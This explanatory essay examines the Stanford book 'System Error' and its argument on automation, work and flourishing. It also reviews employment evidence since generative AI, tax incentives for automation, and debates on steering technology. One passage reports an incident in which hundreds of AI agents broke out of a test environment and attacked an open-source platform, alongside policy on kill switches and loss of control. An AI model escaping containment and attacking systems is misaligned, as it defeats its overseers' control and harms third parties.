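# Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein on automation, work and human flourishing

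## Who the authors are and what their book argues

*System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot* is a 2021 book by three Stanford University professors: the political philosopher Rob Reich, the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein. They argue for bringing the power of large technology companies under democratic control. In one of the book's eight chapters, on automation and work, they ask whether humans can flourish in a world of smart machines. The book was published more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

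Reich, Sahami and Weinstein describe their different routes to the subject on the website for *System Error*. Reich, a former sixth-grade teacher, directed Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society and had written a book on how philanthropy fails democracy. Sahami joined Google in its start-up days and helped invent email spam filtering. He returned to Stanford in 2007 and helped redesign its undergraduate computer science curriculum. He also advised start-ups and was a limited partner in several venture capital funds, so he had a financial stake in the industry the book criticizes. Weinstein went to Washington with President Obama in 2009, worked in the White House, and later served as deputy to Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the United Nations. Rob Reich is not Robert B. Reich, the former US labor secretary who also writes on AI, jobs and basic income, though Stanford's student newspaper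 has called the philosopher Robert.

The book grew out of a Stanford class on ethics, policy and technological change. According to Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), an interview with Reich by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the three had launched the class a few years earlier, and it had become one of Stanford's most popular undergraduate courses. Part of their motive was unease about their own students. Stanford CDDRL's *System Error*, a page on the book from the university's center for research on democracy, describes the three as "troubled by the values" they saw in the student body. Reich told the institute that each also had his own purpose. Weinstein wanted policymakers to gain technical expertise, Sahami wanted students to enter the industry knowing what harm their products could do, and Reich wanted to show that citizens could influence technology through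 democratic means.

### The optimization mindset

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein criticize what they call the optimization mindset, the habit of treating every question as a measurable goal to be reached as efficiently as possible. They trace it to the way engineers learn their trade. In an essay for Time, adapted from the book's first chapter, they note that computer science courses often define algorithm design as the search for an optimal solution to a problem in computational form. That is a reasonable way to teach algorithms, but they worry about what happens when students carry the habit into the rest of life, and they cite a Stanford colleague who tells students that everything in life is an optimization problem. *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, reproduces a passage from the book in which they list "automating repetitive tasks" among the aims that follow from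 this outlook.

Their example is Soylent, a meal replacement powder. In 2013 the software engineer Rob Rhinehart decided that buying food, preparing it and cleaning up afterwards was inefficient, and developed a powder that would meet a person's daily nutritional needs with as little money and time as possible. Soylent may well be the best solution to that problem, but Rhinehart had defined the problem in a way that left out most of the reasons people care about food, such as the pleasure of eating, the company at the table and the culture that a cuisine passes on. The authors concede that nobody has to buy Soylent and that it may be a welcome alternative to fast food for a busy person. They object when the same way of thinking shapes products that people cannot avoid.

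Optimizing requires a quantity to raise or lower, and the authors hold that goals such as freedom, equality and human flourishing are not quantities. Technologists therefore choose a stand-in they can count, which may diverge from the goal. For example, Facebook's stated mission was to bring people closer together, and it measured success by the number of people on the platform. Andrew Bosworth, a vice president at the company, wrote in a 2016 internal memo that anything that connected more people more often was "*de facto* good." The authors ask what follows when connecting people also erodes their privacy or spreads hate speech and misinformation.

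Even when technologists choose a good measure, pursuing it can cause harm. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein use the term "success disaster" for cases in which technologists achieve exactly what they set out to achieve but damage something else. Factory farmers, for example, now raise a chicken for slaughter in 35 days, where it once took 55, but the gain in productivity has come with methane emissions and a greater risk of animal viruses passing to humans. The fault lay in pursuing one value when several were at stake. In such cases, somebody has to decide how much of one value to give up for another.

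Who should make that decision depends on the company's scale. When a small firm makes a questionable trade-off, its customers can go elsewhere, but when the authors wrote, Facebook's content decisions set the rules of expression for more than three billion people. In the Stanford HAI interview, Reich rejected the reply that unhappy users should simply leave, comparing it to telling a person who complains about potholes to stop driving. The authors conclude that democratic institutions should choose between competing values. They do not expect everyone in the industry to agree. At a private dinner in Silicon Valley, where the guests were imagining a new state designed to speed up science and technology, Reich asked whether it would be a democracy. He was told no, because democracy "is too slow, and it holds science back."

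The authors' diagnosis is easier to accept than their remedy. Governments also rely on proxy measures, such as test scores and gross domestic product, so moving a decision from a company to a legislature does not fix the problem of measuring the wrong thing. Reich answered in the interview that people misjudge democracy when they ask whether it produces optimal results. He sees it as a way to settle disagreements fairly among citizens with different values. This is a persuasive account of who should decide, but it does not ensure that they will decide well, or soon enough to matter. The authors are aware of this difficulty. Under one heading in their third chapter, they describe government as complicit in the absence of regulation. Publishers Weekly, in a short review of *System Error*, called their proposals "evenhanded and nuanced."

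### The chapter on smart machines and its terms

The first part of the book covers engineers, investors and their relations with government, and the last covers remedies. The four chapters in between each examine one subject. Chapter 4 is about whether algorithmic decisions can ever be fair, chapter 5 about privacy, and chapter 7 about free speech on the internet. Chapter 6, "Can Humans Flourish in a World of Smart Machines?", runs to 34 pages. Its headings, as listed by Barnes & Noble, start with "Beware the Bogeyman" and then cover what is smart about such machines, whether automation is good for the human race, poverty, freedom, the costs of adjustment, and what society can offer those who are left behind.

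The word "flourish" connects this chapter to the book's general argument, because human flourishing is one of the goals the authors say no one can compute. An employer considering replacing a worker with a machine can calculate the wages saved and the change in output, but that calculation leaves out what the job contributed to the worker's life. In a joint summary of *System Error* for the Next Big Idea Club, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein ask what part labor plays in a fulfilling life and treat the effects of AI on work as something societies can still plan for.

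Debates about this question depend on a few terms that are easy to confuse. Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. If a company installs software to calculate its payroll, which a clerk used to work out by hand, it has automated a task. Displacement occurs if the clerk loses the job, or keeps the job but loses that task, whether or not the clerk finds other work. Technological unemployment, a stronger term, means lasting joblessness caused by machines. It would apply if such clerks remained out of work because machines had taken over what they could do. Augmentation is the use of technology to make a worker more capable while the worker still does the job. The clerk might keep charge of the payroll and use the software to catch errors that once went unnoticed.

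These distinctions affect what we can conclude from any piece of evidence. Software could replace every payroll clerk in a city without causing any technological unemployment, provided the clerks moved into other work. The unemployment rate can be low even when many workers have been displaced, and it doesn't measure whether the new jobs are as good as the old ones.

Flourishing is the broadest of the terms and the hardest to observe. It means living well as a whole, which includes purpose, relationships and freedom as well as income. If the state paid the displaced clerk the old salary, the clerk would lose no income, but whether the clerk still flourished would depend on what else the job had provided and what the clerk could now do with the time.

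### The authors' work since 2021

Stanford still offers the course, *CS182*, but the place of work in it has changed. The winter 2025-26 syllabus lists Reich and Sahami as the two professors and does not list Weinstein. The course has four units. Three of them, on algorithmic decision-making, privacy and the power of private platforms, correspond closely to chapters 4, 5 and 7 of the book. The fourth, on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), takes the place of the book's chapter on smart machines. The labor and economic effects of generative AI are one of four topics in that unit. The others are how the systems work and what risks they carry, how governments should oversee them, and whether developers should release models openly.

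In their course, Reich and Sahami assign the *Time* excerpt from chapter 1 in the first week and chapter 7 in February, but not chapter 6. The readings for the main session on labor, on March 4, include a 2024 document on "just transitions" for American workers and papers on insecure code, safety evaluation and how people use AI systems. A study of generative AI in the workplace is optional, as are two readings on employee surveillance in the privacy unit. The last discussion section, on March 13, covers the low-paid workers who prepare data for AI.

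This does not show that the two have lost interest in work. Any account of smart machines from 2021 has dated badly, far more than an account of free speech, so newer readings are the obvious replacement. "Automation" also remains in the title of the first full lecture. But most of the unit now covers the technology's risks and regulation, and students meet employment as one of its several consequences.

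Reich's public work has moved further toward safety. He served as a senior advisor to the United States AI Safety Institute, a federal body, during the Biden administration. Then, on September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until mid-November to recommend changes to AI safety law in consultation with national experts. Newsom set four questions:

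- whether large AI developers should have independent inspectors on site;
- whether outsiders should verify the developers' safety documents;
- whether to require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models;
- whether developers should have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

None of the four is about employment. In the preamble, Newsom mentions earlier reports on preparing the state's own workforce for AI and refers to sharing AI's economic benefits with workers in affected industries.

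Five days later Newsom's office named the experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists Reich with Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and law, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Reich's statement was about testing, evaluation and independent oversight. It has some continuity with the book, since in 2021 he was already calling for independent auditors to inspect algorithmic decisions, especially those of public institutions.

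Reich now has a different danger in mind, however. In an interview with the Stanford Daily, reported in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group* (Pinney, 2026), he pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform. He said that even a sandbox no agent could escape would be only a "band-aid," and that better measurement of AI systems would do more good. The interview was about security and did not cover jobs. Reich mentioned AI entering "our work world," but as a place where misbehaving agents could do damage.

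The state agency's report appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends mandatory safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development. It also wants the state to have the power to order an emergency shutdown, and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Reich and the other three advised on the report but did not write it, so its proposals may not reflect Reich's views in every detail.

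Newsom signed a separate order on employment on May 21, 2026, four months before he appointed Reich to advise on safety. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), the order directed state agencies to study severance standards, job training and early warning signs of layoffs, with advice from labor, industry and academic experts.

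## Job displacement and the value of work

In their summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Reich and colleagues make their argument about work briefly, partly through questions. They claim that AI can take over tasks in skilled professions as well as manual jobs, giving taxi drivers, truck drivers and radiologists as examples, and that the effects on people's livelihoods will be uneven. They also ask about labor and a fulfilling life, which implies that a worker who loses a job loses more than the pay. If these premises hold, a society has to judge automation by its effect on people's lives as well as on output.

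Reich and Sahami also pair drivers with radiologists in *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, the lecture slides for their 2026 course. They credit the pairing to Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, and add creative work with the note "maybe?". On their slide, Ford predicts that AI will bring large productivity gains but massive unemployment. The argument in *System Error* does not depend on that forecast, since displacement can harm workers even when unemployment stays low.

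It is less clear who loses most. According to a computer-generated online summary of their book, Reich and colleagues argue in the chapter that millions of jobs are at high risk, including those of truck drivers and customer service agents, and that lower-income workers will suffer disproportionately. But if software can also do the work of radiologists, who earn far more than most workers, income is a poor guide to who is at risk. It is a better guide to who can withstand losing a job, because a radiologist usually has savings and a medical degree to fall back on.

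### Washing machines, drivers and radiologists

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein use the washing machine as an example of automation that nobody regrets. It saved time for households, who wanted clean clothes and placed no value on scrubbing them. But it also threatened the income of people who washed clothes for a living, so whether anybody misses a task depends on who was doing it and on what terms.

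Driving is harder to classify. Some people love it, and Reich and Sahami devote a slide to the German word *Fahrvergnügen*, the pleasure of driving. They ask when we should preserve human agency even if an autonomous system would produce better outcomes, and warn that such systems might diminish agency, corrode freedom and eliminate responsibility. These worries apply mainly to people who drive by choice. A taxi driver at the end of a night shift probably gets little pleasure from driving and has more reason to worry about paying the rent.

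The possible benefits are also large. Reich and Sahami point their students to a 2015 article in The Atlantic which suggested that self-driving cars could save 300,000 American lives per decade. If that is even roughly right, drivers' attachment to their work is not enough reason to keep humans at the wheel. It may still be a reason to help the drivers, since they would bear part of the burden of making the public safer. Reich and Sahami raise a similar problem about physical risk, citing the philosopher John Rawls's objection that utilitarians, in adding up gains and losses, fail to take seriously the distinction between persons.

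How much of a driver's job AI replaces depends on the system. In another lecture, Reich and Sahami sort AI systems by the role they leave to a human. A car that warns of lane drift leaves the driver in charge. A car that drives itself but needs a person to intervene turns driving into supervision, and safety experts fear that people will stop paying attention. Only a car that needs nobody at the wheel removes the job. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, though most taxis and trucks still have human drivers.

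Reich, Sahami and Weinstein move too quickly from the automation of a task to the loss of a job when they discuss radiologists. They ask what happens to "the radiologists replaced by" Google's breast cancer prediction system, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, which also includes advising other doctors and performing biopsies. Reich and Sahami's slides now list diagnosis as a use in which an algorithm makes a suggestion and a doctor makes the final judgment. Forecasts of job losses differ widely for a similar reason. Oxford researchers once rated whole occupations and put 47 percent of jobs at high risk of automation. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated 9 percent after looking at the tasks that individual workers did.

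Hospitals still employ radiologists five years after the book came out, but workers who keep their jobs may find their skills worth less. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as eliminate jobs. If software took over the routine scans, radiologists could spend their days on difficult cases, which few people are trained to handle. But if it took over the difficult cases, people with less training might be able to do the rest, and pay would fall. Autor and Thompson consider scenarios ranging from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labor, and think it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive.

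### What a job provides besides pay

The claim that work gives people more than pay is the hardest premise to establish. According to the same online summary, the chapter draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which Reich and Sahami also teach in their lecture on AI. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Once connected, you would feel that you were writing a great poem or bringing about world peace, and you would not remember connecting. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for the rest of your life. Anyone who refuses must care about something besides how life feels, such as actually writing the poem.

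Applied to automation, the thought experiment suggests that people could be comfortable and content with machines doing everything for them and still lack something that matters. The worry in the chapter, as summarized, is that people will give up their agency in small steps, without ever deciding to.

Reich and Sahami also show their students an opposing view from the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks life in virtual reality can, in principle, have the same sort of value as life outside it. A more serious problem for the argument about jobs is that Nozick's machine takes away all real activity, while losing a job does not. A displaced worker with a secure income could still raise children, repair boats or sing in a choir. The thought experiment supports the claim that people need to do things for themselves, but it gives no reason to think they need an employer.

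Many jobs also offer little that anyone would miss. In their first chapter, Reich and colleagues quote Rob Rhinehart, the inventor of Soylent, on farm work. Rhinehart called agriculture "one of the most dangerous and dirty jobs out there," noted that the underclass had traditionally done it, and thought machines should take it over. He was thinking of the workers as well as of efficiency. Employers can also make tolerable jobs worse. In Stanford HAI's *Future of Work* (2021), Reich discussed bossware, software that monitors, schedules or scores employees. The institute's writer called the dehumanization of labor a significant problem alongside job loss.

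The washing machine example shows that Reich, Sahami and Weinstein do not defend every task. They could also point out that most working-age adults get their income from a job, and many get much of their daily company and routine from it. Someone who loses the job has to replace all of these at once, usually with less money. The objection that people could find purpose elsewhere is therefore strongest where income is secure, as it would be under a generous basic income. For most displaced workers today, the premise holds even if paid work has no special value in itself.

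The economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives a more exact account of what a job might provide. In *Replaceable but Employed*, he models workers who value both producing something useful and the difference that their own performance makes. A machine that could do the task leaves the first unchanged but reduces the second, even if nobody uses the machine. For example, if a translator's client could get the same text from software, the translation is as useful as before, but the translator knows that the client could have had it anyway.

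In Gans's model, this loss of meaning can itself lead to displacement. Suppose a worker would do a meaningful job for $30 an hour but would want $35 once the meaning had gone. A machine that costs the equivalent of $33 an hour would be more expensive than the worker before the loss of meaning but cheaper afterward. If existing contracts hold the wage at its old level, current employees bear the loss instead. An invention can be profitable and still leave people worse off overall, because the inventor does not pay for the meaning lost at firms that never adopt the machine.

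Gans's result depends on an assumption about what workers care about, and some evidence points the other way. At the Hoover Institution in March 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson cited a study in which AI improved job satisfaction as well as productivity (Stanford University, 2026). AI may make work more satisfying when it helps with a frustrating part of the job, but it may make workers feel unnecessary when it could do the whole job.

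### Past automation and slow growth

Past fears of automation have often proved wrong. As an essay in The New York Review of Books recounts, people worried about machines taking their jobs in 1935 and again in the early 1960s, and near-full employment followed both times, though a world war brought it about in the first case. In 2013 an Associated Press investigation warned that technology was wiping out middle-class jobs and that most would never return. By late 2019 the US unemployment rate had fallen to about 3.5 percent.

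Machines reduce the demand for labor in the tasks they take over. But they also lower costs, which lets customers buy more, and they create new tasks for people. Reich and Sahami present both sides to their students. On one slide, they give a forecast that generative AI could substitute for up to a quarter of current work, then observe that new jobs have historically offset displacement. They also ask students to imagine a team of software engineers that becomes 25 percent more productive with AI. The company could take on 25 percent more projects with the same staff, or do the same work with a fifth fewer engineers. The outcome depends partly on how much more software its customers want.

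This history answers Ford well, but Reich, Sahami and Weinstein less well. New jobs may appear in another city, require different skills or go to younger people, so a displaced worker can be permanently worse off even if total employment recovers. Earlier machines also left many tasks that people did better, and AI may not always leave such tasks.

The economic historian Aaron Benanav argues that slow economic growth, rather than automation, explains the weak demand for labor. Employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of growth in output per worker. If output rises by 3 percent a year and output per worker by 2 percent, employment rises by about 1 percent. Jobs can therefore become scarce because machines raise output per worker quickly or because output growth slows. Benanav favors the second explanation. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale,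 output per worker should have risen quickly, but in the decades before the book it grew slowly in most rich countries.

This is a strong argument against blaming robots for the weak labor markets of those years. It is less useful as a forecast, because the productivity figures predate the spread of generative AI. It also does little to weaken the authors' concern about displaced workers. In a slow economy, a driver who loses a job has fewer good ones to move to, so each displacement does more harm.

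### Employment since the arrival of generative AI

The most prominent evidence of harm comes from Stanford, Reich's own university. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare employment by age and by occupations' exposure to generative AI. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so that a company cutting staff across the board would not by itself produce the result. They found that since the technology came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent in relative terms, while experienced workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. Bharat Chandar discussed the effects of AI on jobs with Reich in Stanford's *Democracy and Disagreement* in March 2026.

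In a revision from August 2026, with data through June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. The researchers find no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

The 19 percent figure is a comparison between two groups, so it does not necessarily mean that employment fell. Suppose both groups began with 100 workers. If the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap would leave the exposed group at about 89. If the less exposed group grew to 130, the same gap would leave the exposed group at about 105, more than it started with.

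Critics objected to the original study immediately, Fortune (2026) reports. One objection is that the decline was already under way when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have started it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a January paper, makes this objection in its title.

Another dispute is about how age groups change. Workers age out of the 22-to-25 bracket every year, and employers must hire new young workers to replace them. When hiring slows for any reason, the youngest group can shrink even if no employer has singled out junior staff. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) includes this argument in a review of the evidence. Comparing young workers in exposed jobs with less exposed peers partly answers the objection, since a general hiring slowdown should affect both groups. It does not rule out that hiring fell more sharply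 in exposed fields, such as software, for reasons unrelated to AI.

The same review covers a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger of firms that had adopted AI. Junior employment at these firms fell relative to senior employment, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors, not because more juniors left. This ties the decline more closely to AI, although firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Because the decline came mainly from reduced hiring, much of the harm may be hard to see. A graduate who is never hired is never laid off and receives no severance pay, but still misses the years in which people learn a profession.

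Studies of whole workforces have found much less. Chandar, working separately with a national household survey, found no systematic difference in employment patterns between more and less exposed occupations. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

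Freelancers felt the effects sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. UK firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

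These results are compatible because young people in highly exposed jobs make up a small share of the workforce, so even a large change among them barely changes the national total. The evidence fits Reich, Sahami and Weinstein's claim that losses fall unevenly, though so far age and type of task seem to matter more than low income. It does not fit Ford's prediction of massive unemployment. Payroll records and employment surveys show who has a job but seldom what the job means to them, so this evidence leaves the value of work largely unexamined.

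The systems behind most of this evidence were much weaker than today's. When *System Error* came out, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which Reich and Sahami introduce to students as a program that predicts the next word in a sentence. Early coding assistants helped people program but left them in charge. In a GitHub study that Reich and Sahami cite, developers who used the company's Copilot assistant finished a task 55 percent faster. AI agents can now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reich and Sahami's slides include a scenario in which nobody reviews an agent's work until the agent has reached its goal.

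The Danish results therefore offer only limited reassurance, because Humlum and Vestergaard studied workers with chatbots. An employer has much more reason to cut junior hiring when an agent can finish a junior employee's assignment alone. But employers need time to reorganize work around a new tool, so even the payroll data through June 2026 may capture only the early effects of agents.

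## Whether automation can be steered toward helping workers

Employers now have to decide whether to use AI agents in place of junior staff or to help them do more. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein think the public can influence such decisions. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt to it.

Strong determinism is the view that the course of automation is fixed, so once software can read scans, hospitals will replace radiologists whatever anyone decides. Weak determinism is the view that people have choices, but competition makes some outcomes very likely. If a trucking company buys driverless trucks and cuts its prices, for example, even rivals that want to keep their drivers will lose customers unless they do the same.

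Reich and colleagues write in their joint summary that the effects of new technologies are "neither preordained nor fixed in stone." One reason is that technology reflects its makers' values, and they could have chosen others. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Reich gave the example of WhatsApp and Signal. Their designers put privacy first, so even the police cannot get the content of a message from the companies, but the designers could have given more weight to public safety. Another reason is that governments, consumers and the people a technology affects all push for rules that suit them, so companies do not write the rules alone.

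These points refute the strong form but are less effective against the weak form. One of Reich, Sahami and Weinstein's examples shows how limited a developer's control can be. In 2014 Amazon tried to build software that would screen résumés by learning from past hiring. The software marked down résumés that included the word "women," which nobody at Amazon had intended. Amazon could still reject the software, and it scrapped the project after engineers tried to remove the bias but could not rule out further discrimination.

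Reich, Sahami and Weinstein also ask whether AI will bring a shorter working week and a basic income or a far more unequal world. They reply that the answer is "entirely in our control," provided people have the foresight to plan now. This is too strong, because even with perfect foresight, the owner of a trucking company does not control what rivals do. A law can constrain those rivals, because it binds every company in the country at once. The weak form of determinism is therefore a good reason to rely on public rules rather than employers' goodwill, as they recommend, although one country's law does not bind foreign competitors.

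Businesses often say that they have to automate to stay competitive. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans recounts how the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote *Power and Progress* (2023), respond to this claim. They reply that countries where labor has more power have made different choices about technology, and their companies still compete globally. Gans disagrees with them about AI but finds this reply compelling. It suggests that companies can make different choices about technology and stay competitive, though countries with a long history of strong unions may have options that the United States could not copy quickly.

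### Augmentation and replacement

In 2021 Acemoglu led Boston Review's forum on this question, *Redesigning AI*, and Reich was one of the respondents. *The AI road not taken*, an excerpt from Acemoglu's lead essay, contrasts two uses of AI in schools. Software that grades homework replaces part of a teacher's work, while other software could help the teacher adapt material to different students in real time. This would be a new task, so schools might want more teachers. Acemoglu sees similar opportunities for nurses, and for manual workers who could use augmented reality to work more precisely alongside robots.

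Acemoglu gives several reasons why companies may not build such tools even if they are useful. A company that invents a new kind of task for nurses cannot collect the higher wages that nurses earn from it, so it has too little incentive to invent one. The fulfillment that people get from a good job doesn't appear in any company's accounts either. Researchers also crowd into whichever approach is ahead, even when another would be more productive, and switching later is hard.

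Acemoglu adds that the market's record is poor. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. In the United States it grew by almost 2 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only a little over 0.5 percent a year in the three decades before the essay. The slowdown is weak evidence for augmentation in particular, because growth could have slowed for reasons unrelated to the kind of technology companies chose.

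Reich shares Acemoglu's aim. In a July 2021 interview with Stanford HAI, he said financial reward and social esteem should go to companies that augment workers rather than displace them. He wanted developers to involve the workers a product would affect, and he wanted the government to change the tax system and research funding.

### The tax argument

Reich told the institute that the United States taxes human labor at about 25 percent and software or computer equipment at 5 percent. He supports a proposal by Acemoglu, Brynjolfsson and others to cut payroll taxes and raise taxes on capital investment. He later included a similar change in tax incentives among the remedies in *System Error*.

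Suppose a worker and a machine can do the same job for a year. Before tax, the worker costs $50,000 and the machine $55,000, so the employer hires the worker. If we treat tax as a mark-up on the price, Reich's rates of 25 percent on the worker and 5 percent on the machine raise the costs to $62,500 and $57,750. The employer now buys the machine, although it uses more resources to do the same work. If both were taxed at 15 percent, the worker would be cheaper again.

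Reich's figures go back to *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). They put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 percent, and the rate on software and equipment at about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. The rounded figures of 25 and 5 percent appear in a later research brief by the same economists, which Sara Brown summarized for MIT's business school. Reich cited the lowest capital rate in the series, but it was the current rate when he spoke.

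The mark-up oversimplifies how both tax rates work. The labor rate is the share of an employer's total spending on a worker that goes to tax, including the worker's own income tax. At a 25 percent rate, the employer has to spend about $66,700 for the worker to keep $50,000. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the capital rate is the share of an investment's return that goes to tax over the investment's life, so it does not apply to the price of the machine.

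Most of a machine's yearly cost comes from wear. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that equipment loses 13.9 percent of its value each year and that shareholders want a return of 4.36 percent. On those figures, the return is only about a quarter of the machine's $55,000 yearly cost, and the tax applies only to that quarter.

| How the tax applies | Rate on labor | Rate on machine | Cost of worker | Cost of machine |
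|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0% | 0% | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Simple mark-up | 25% | 5% | $62,500 | $57,750 |
| Simple mark-up | 15% | 15% | $57,500 | $63,250 |
| Share of pay, share of return | 25% | 5% | about $66,700 | about $55,700 |
| Share of pay, share of return | 15% | 15% | about $58,800 | about $57,300 |

Calculated this way, tax still makes the machine cheaper than the worker, and by a wider margin. Equal rates no longer make the worker cheaper, but they shrink the gap from about $11,000 to about $1,500, almost entirely because the tax on labor is lower. Reich's proposal to cut payroll taxes would therefore do more for workers than his proposal to tax machines, if the government could replace the revenue from payroll taxes, which pay for most of Social Security.

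Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital, and that moving to these from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by 4 percent. Their reasoning depends on what they call so-so automation. A company that is nearly indifferent between a worker and a machine saves very little by switching, but the displaced worker may lose a lot. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lower taxes on investment, objects that this ignores the productive things a cashier can do once freed from the checkout. That would be a good answer if displaced workers usually found equally good jobs, but studies that Acemoglu and colleagues cite put their long-run loss of earnings at 5 to 25 percent.

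Economists also disagree about how much people cut saving and investment when tax reduces the return. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a modest response. Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on their paper, cited estimates about ten times as large or more. Robert Hall suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent. Restrepo replied that the gains in employment remained when they assumed a larger response. Even Hall's figure is double the 5 percent that Reich cited, so the claim that the United States taxed machines too lightly in 2021 is better supported than any exact target rate.

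Congress has since moved further from Reich's proposal. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it, but the share they could deduct immediately had fallen to 40 percent by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored the full deduction. The IRS (2026) describes it as permanent for eligible property that a company acquires after January 19, 2025. The Tax Foundation notes that software also qualifies.

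For example, a company that pays the 21 percent corporate rate and buys a $100,000 machine can now deduct the full price in the first year, which cuts that year's tax by $21,000. Without the new rule it would get the same deductions over several years, so the company gains only from having the money sooner, as Zwick pointed out about earlier versions of the rule. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the change reduced the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 percent. A 2.3 percent reduction saves less than $1,300 a year on a machine that costs $55,000 a year. As Brookings (2026) observes, the law also lowered taxes on labor, but it did so through the income tax, not the payroll tax that Reich wanted to cut.

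### Public research

In "Why AI Needs Academia," his response in the Boston Review forum, Reich argued that the frontier of AI science should be in universities, according to Boston Review's summary. His reasoning, given in the July 2021 interview, was that companies tend to develop machines that take over people's jobs because they answer to investors who want quick profits, while academic researchers don't face that pressure and are free to imagine technology that augments workers. Reich asked the federal government to fund a National Research Cloud, which would give universities across the country the computing power for advanced research, and to pay for shared training data.

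The idea survived as the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation opened as a pilot in January 2024. Companies supplied some of the computing power, including $20 million in credits from Microsoft. In *AI's Brain Drain*, Technically Optimistic compared that donation to the salary of one star researcher. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the resource in law, had support from both parties, but Congress did not pass it before the term ended.

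Meanwhile, frontier AI research moved further away from universities. Klyman, Bao and colleagues reported in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (December 2024) that companies had more than a thousand times as much computing power as universities, and that no university in the world could build a system to match theirs. Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe the shift to private laboratories as decisive. An October 2025 article from Stanford HAI still urged universities to reclaim AI research for the public good, but mainly by sharing open data and models across institutions.

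Reich's argument also does not account for companies using published academic research to replace workers. The image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI in 2012 came from the University of Toronto, and Google soon hired the people who built it. His argument is stronger if the goal is for academics to do the work that companies neglect. A university laboratory does not need to train the world's most capable model to build the kind of teaching aid Acemoglu describes, or to find out whether it helps teachers.

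### Objections to steering

The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that innovation needs to be steered away from automation, or that anyone would know how to do it. In *Book review*, his criticism of *Power and Progress* on Noahpinion, he complains that Acemoglu and Johnson describe a "menu of technologies" but give no case in which a union or government made a company choose a different technology to benefit workers. The 1960s unions that Acemoglu and Johnson praise demanded training on new machines that employers had already chosen.

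Smith also thinks the effects of an invention are unpredictable. Experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for them rose. Acemoglu's best-known study found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages, but Smith lists six others, from countries including Canada, Spain and Finland, that link automation to higher employment. Most of the six compare companies or industries, however, and a company with robots may grow by taking business from rivals, which then cut staff. Smith accepts that the overall effect of automation is unknown.

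If nobody can predict which inventions will help workers, a government panel should not be choosing among them. This is a good objection to a special tax on automation, which Acemoglu and Johnson themselves call impractical for now. It hardly applies to Reich's tax proposal, which requires no forecasts. In an interview for Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), Acemoglu made the same point about ending the tax bias, which would leave companies to decide what to automate. Smith prefers wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income, along with stronger bargaining by workers. The subsidies would work much like a payroll tax cut, so Smith and Reich are closer on policy than their views of technology suggest.

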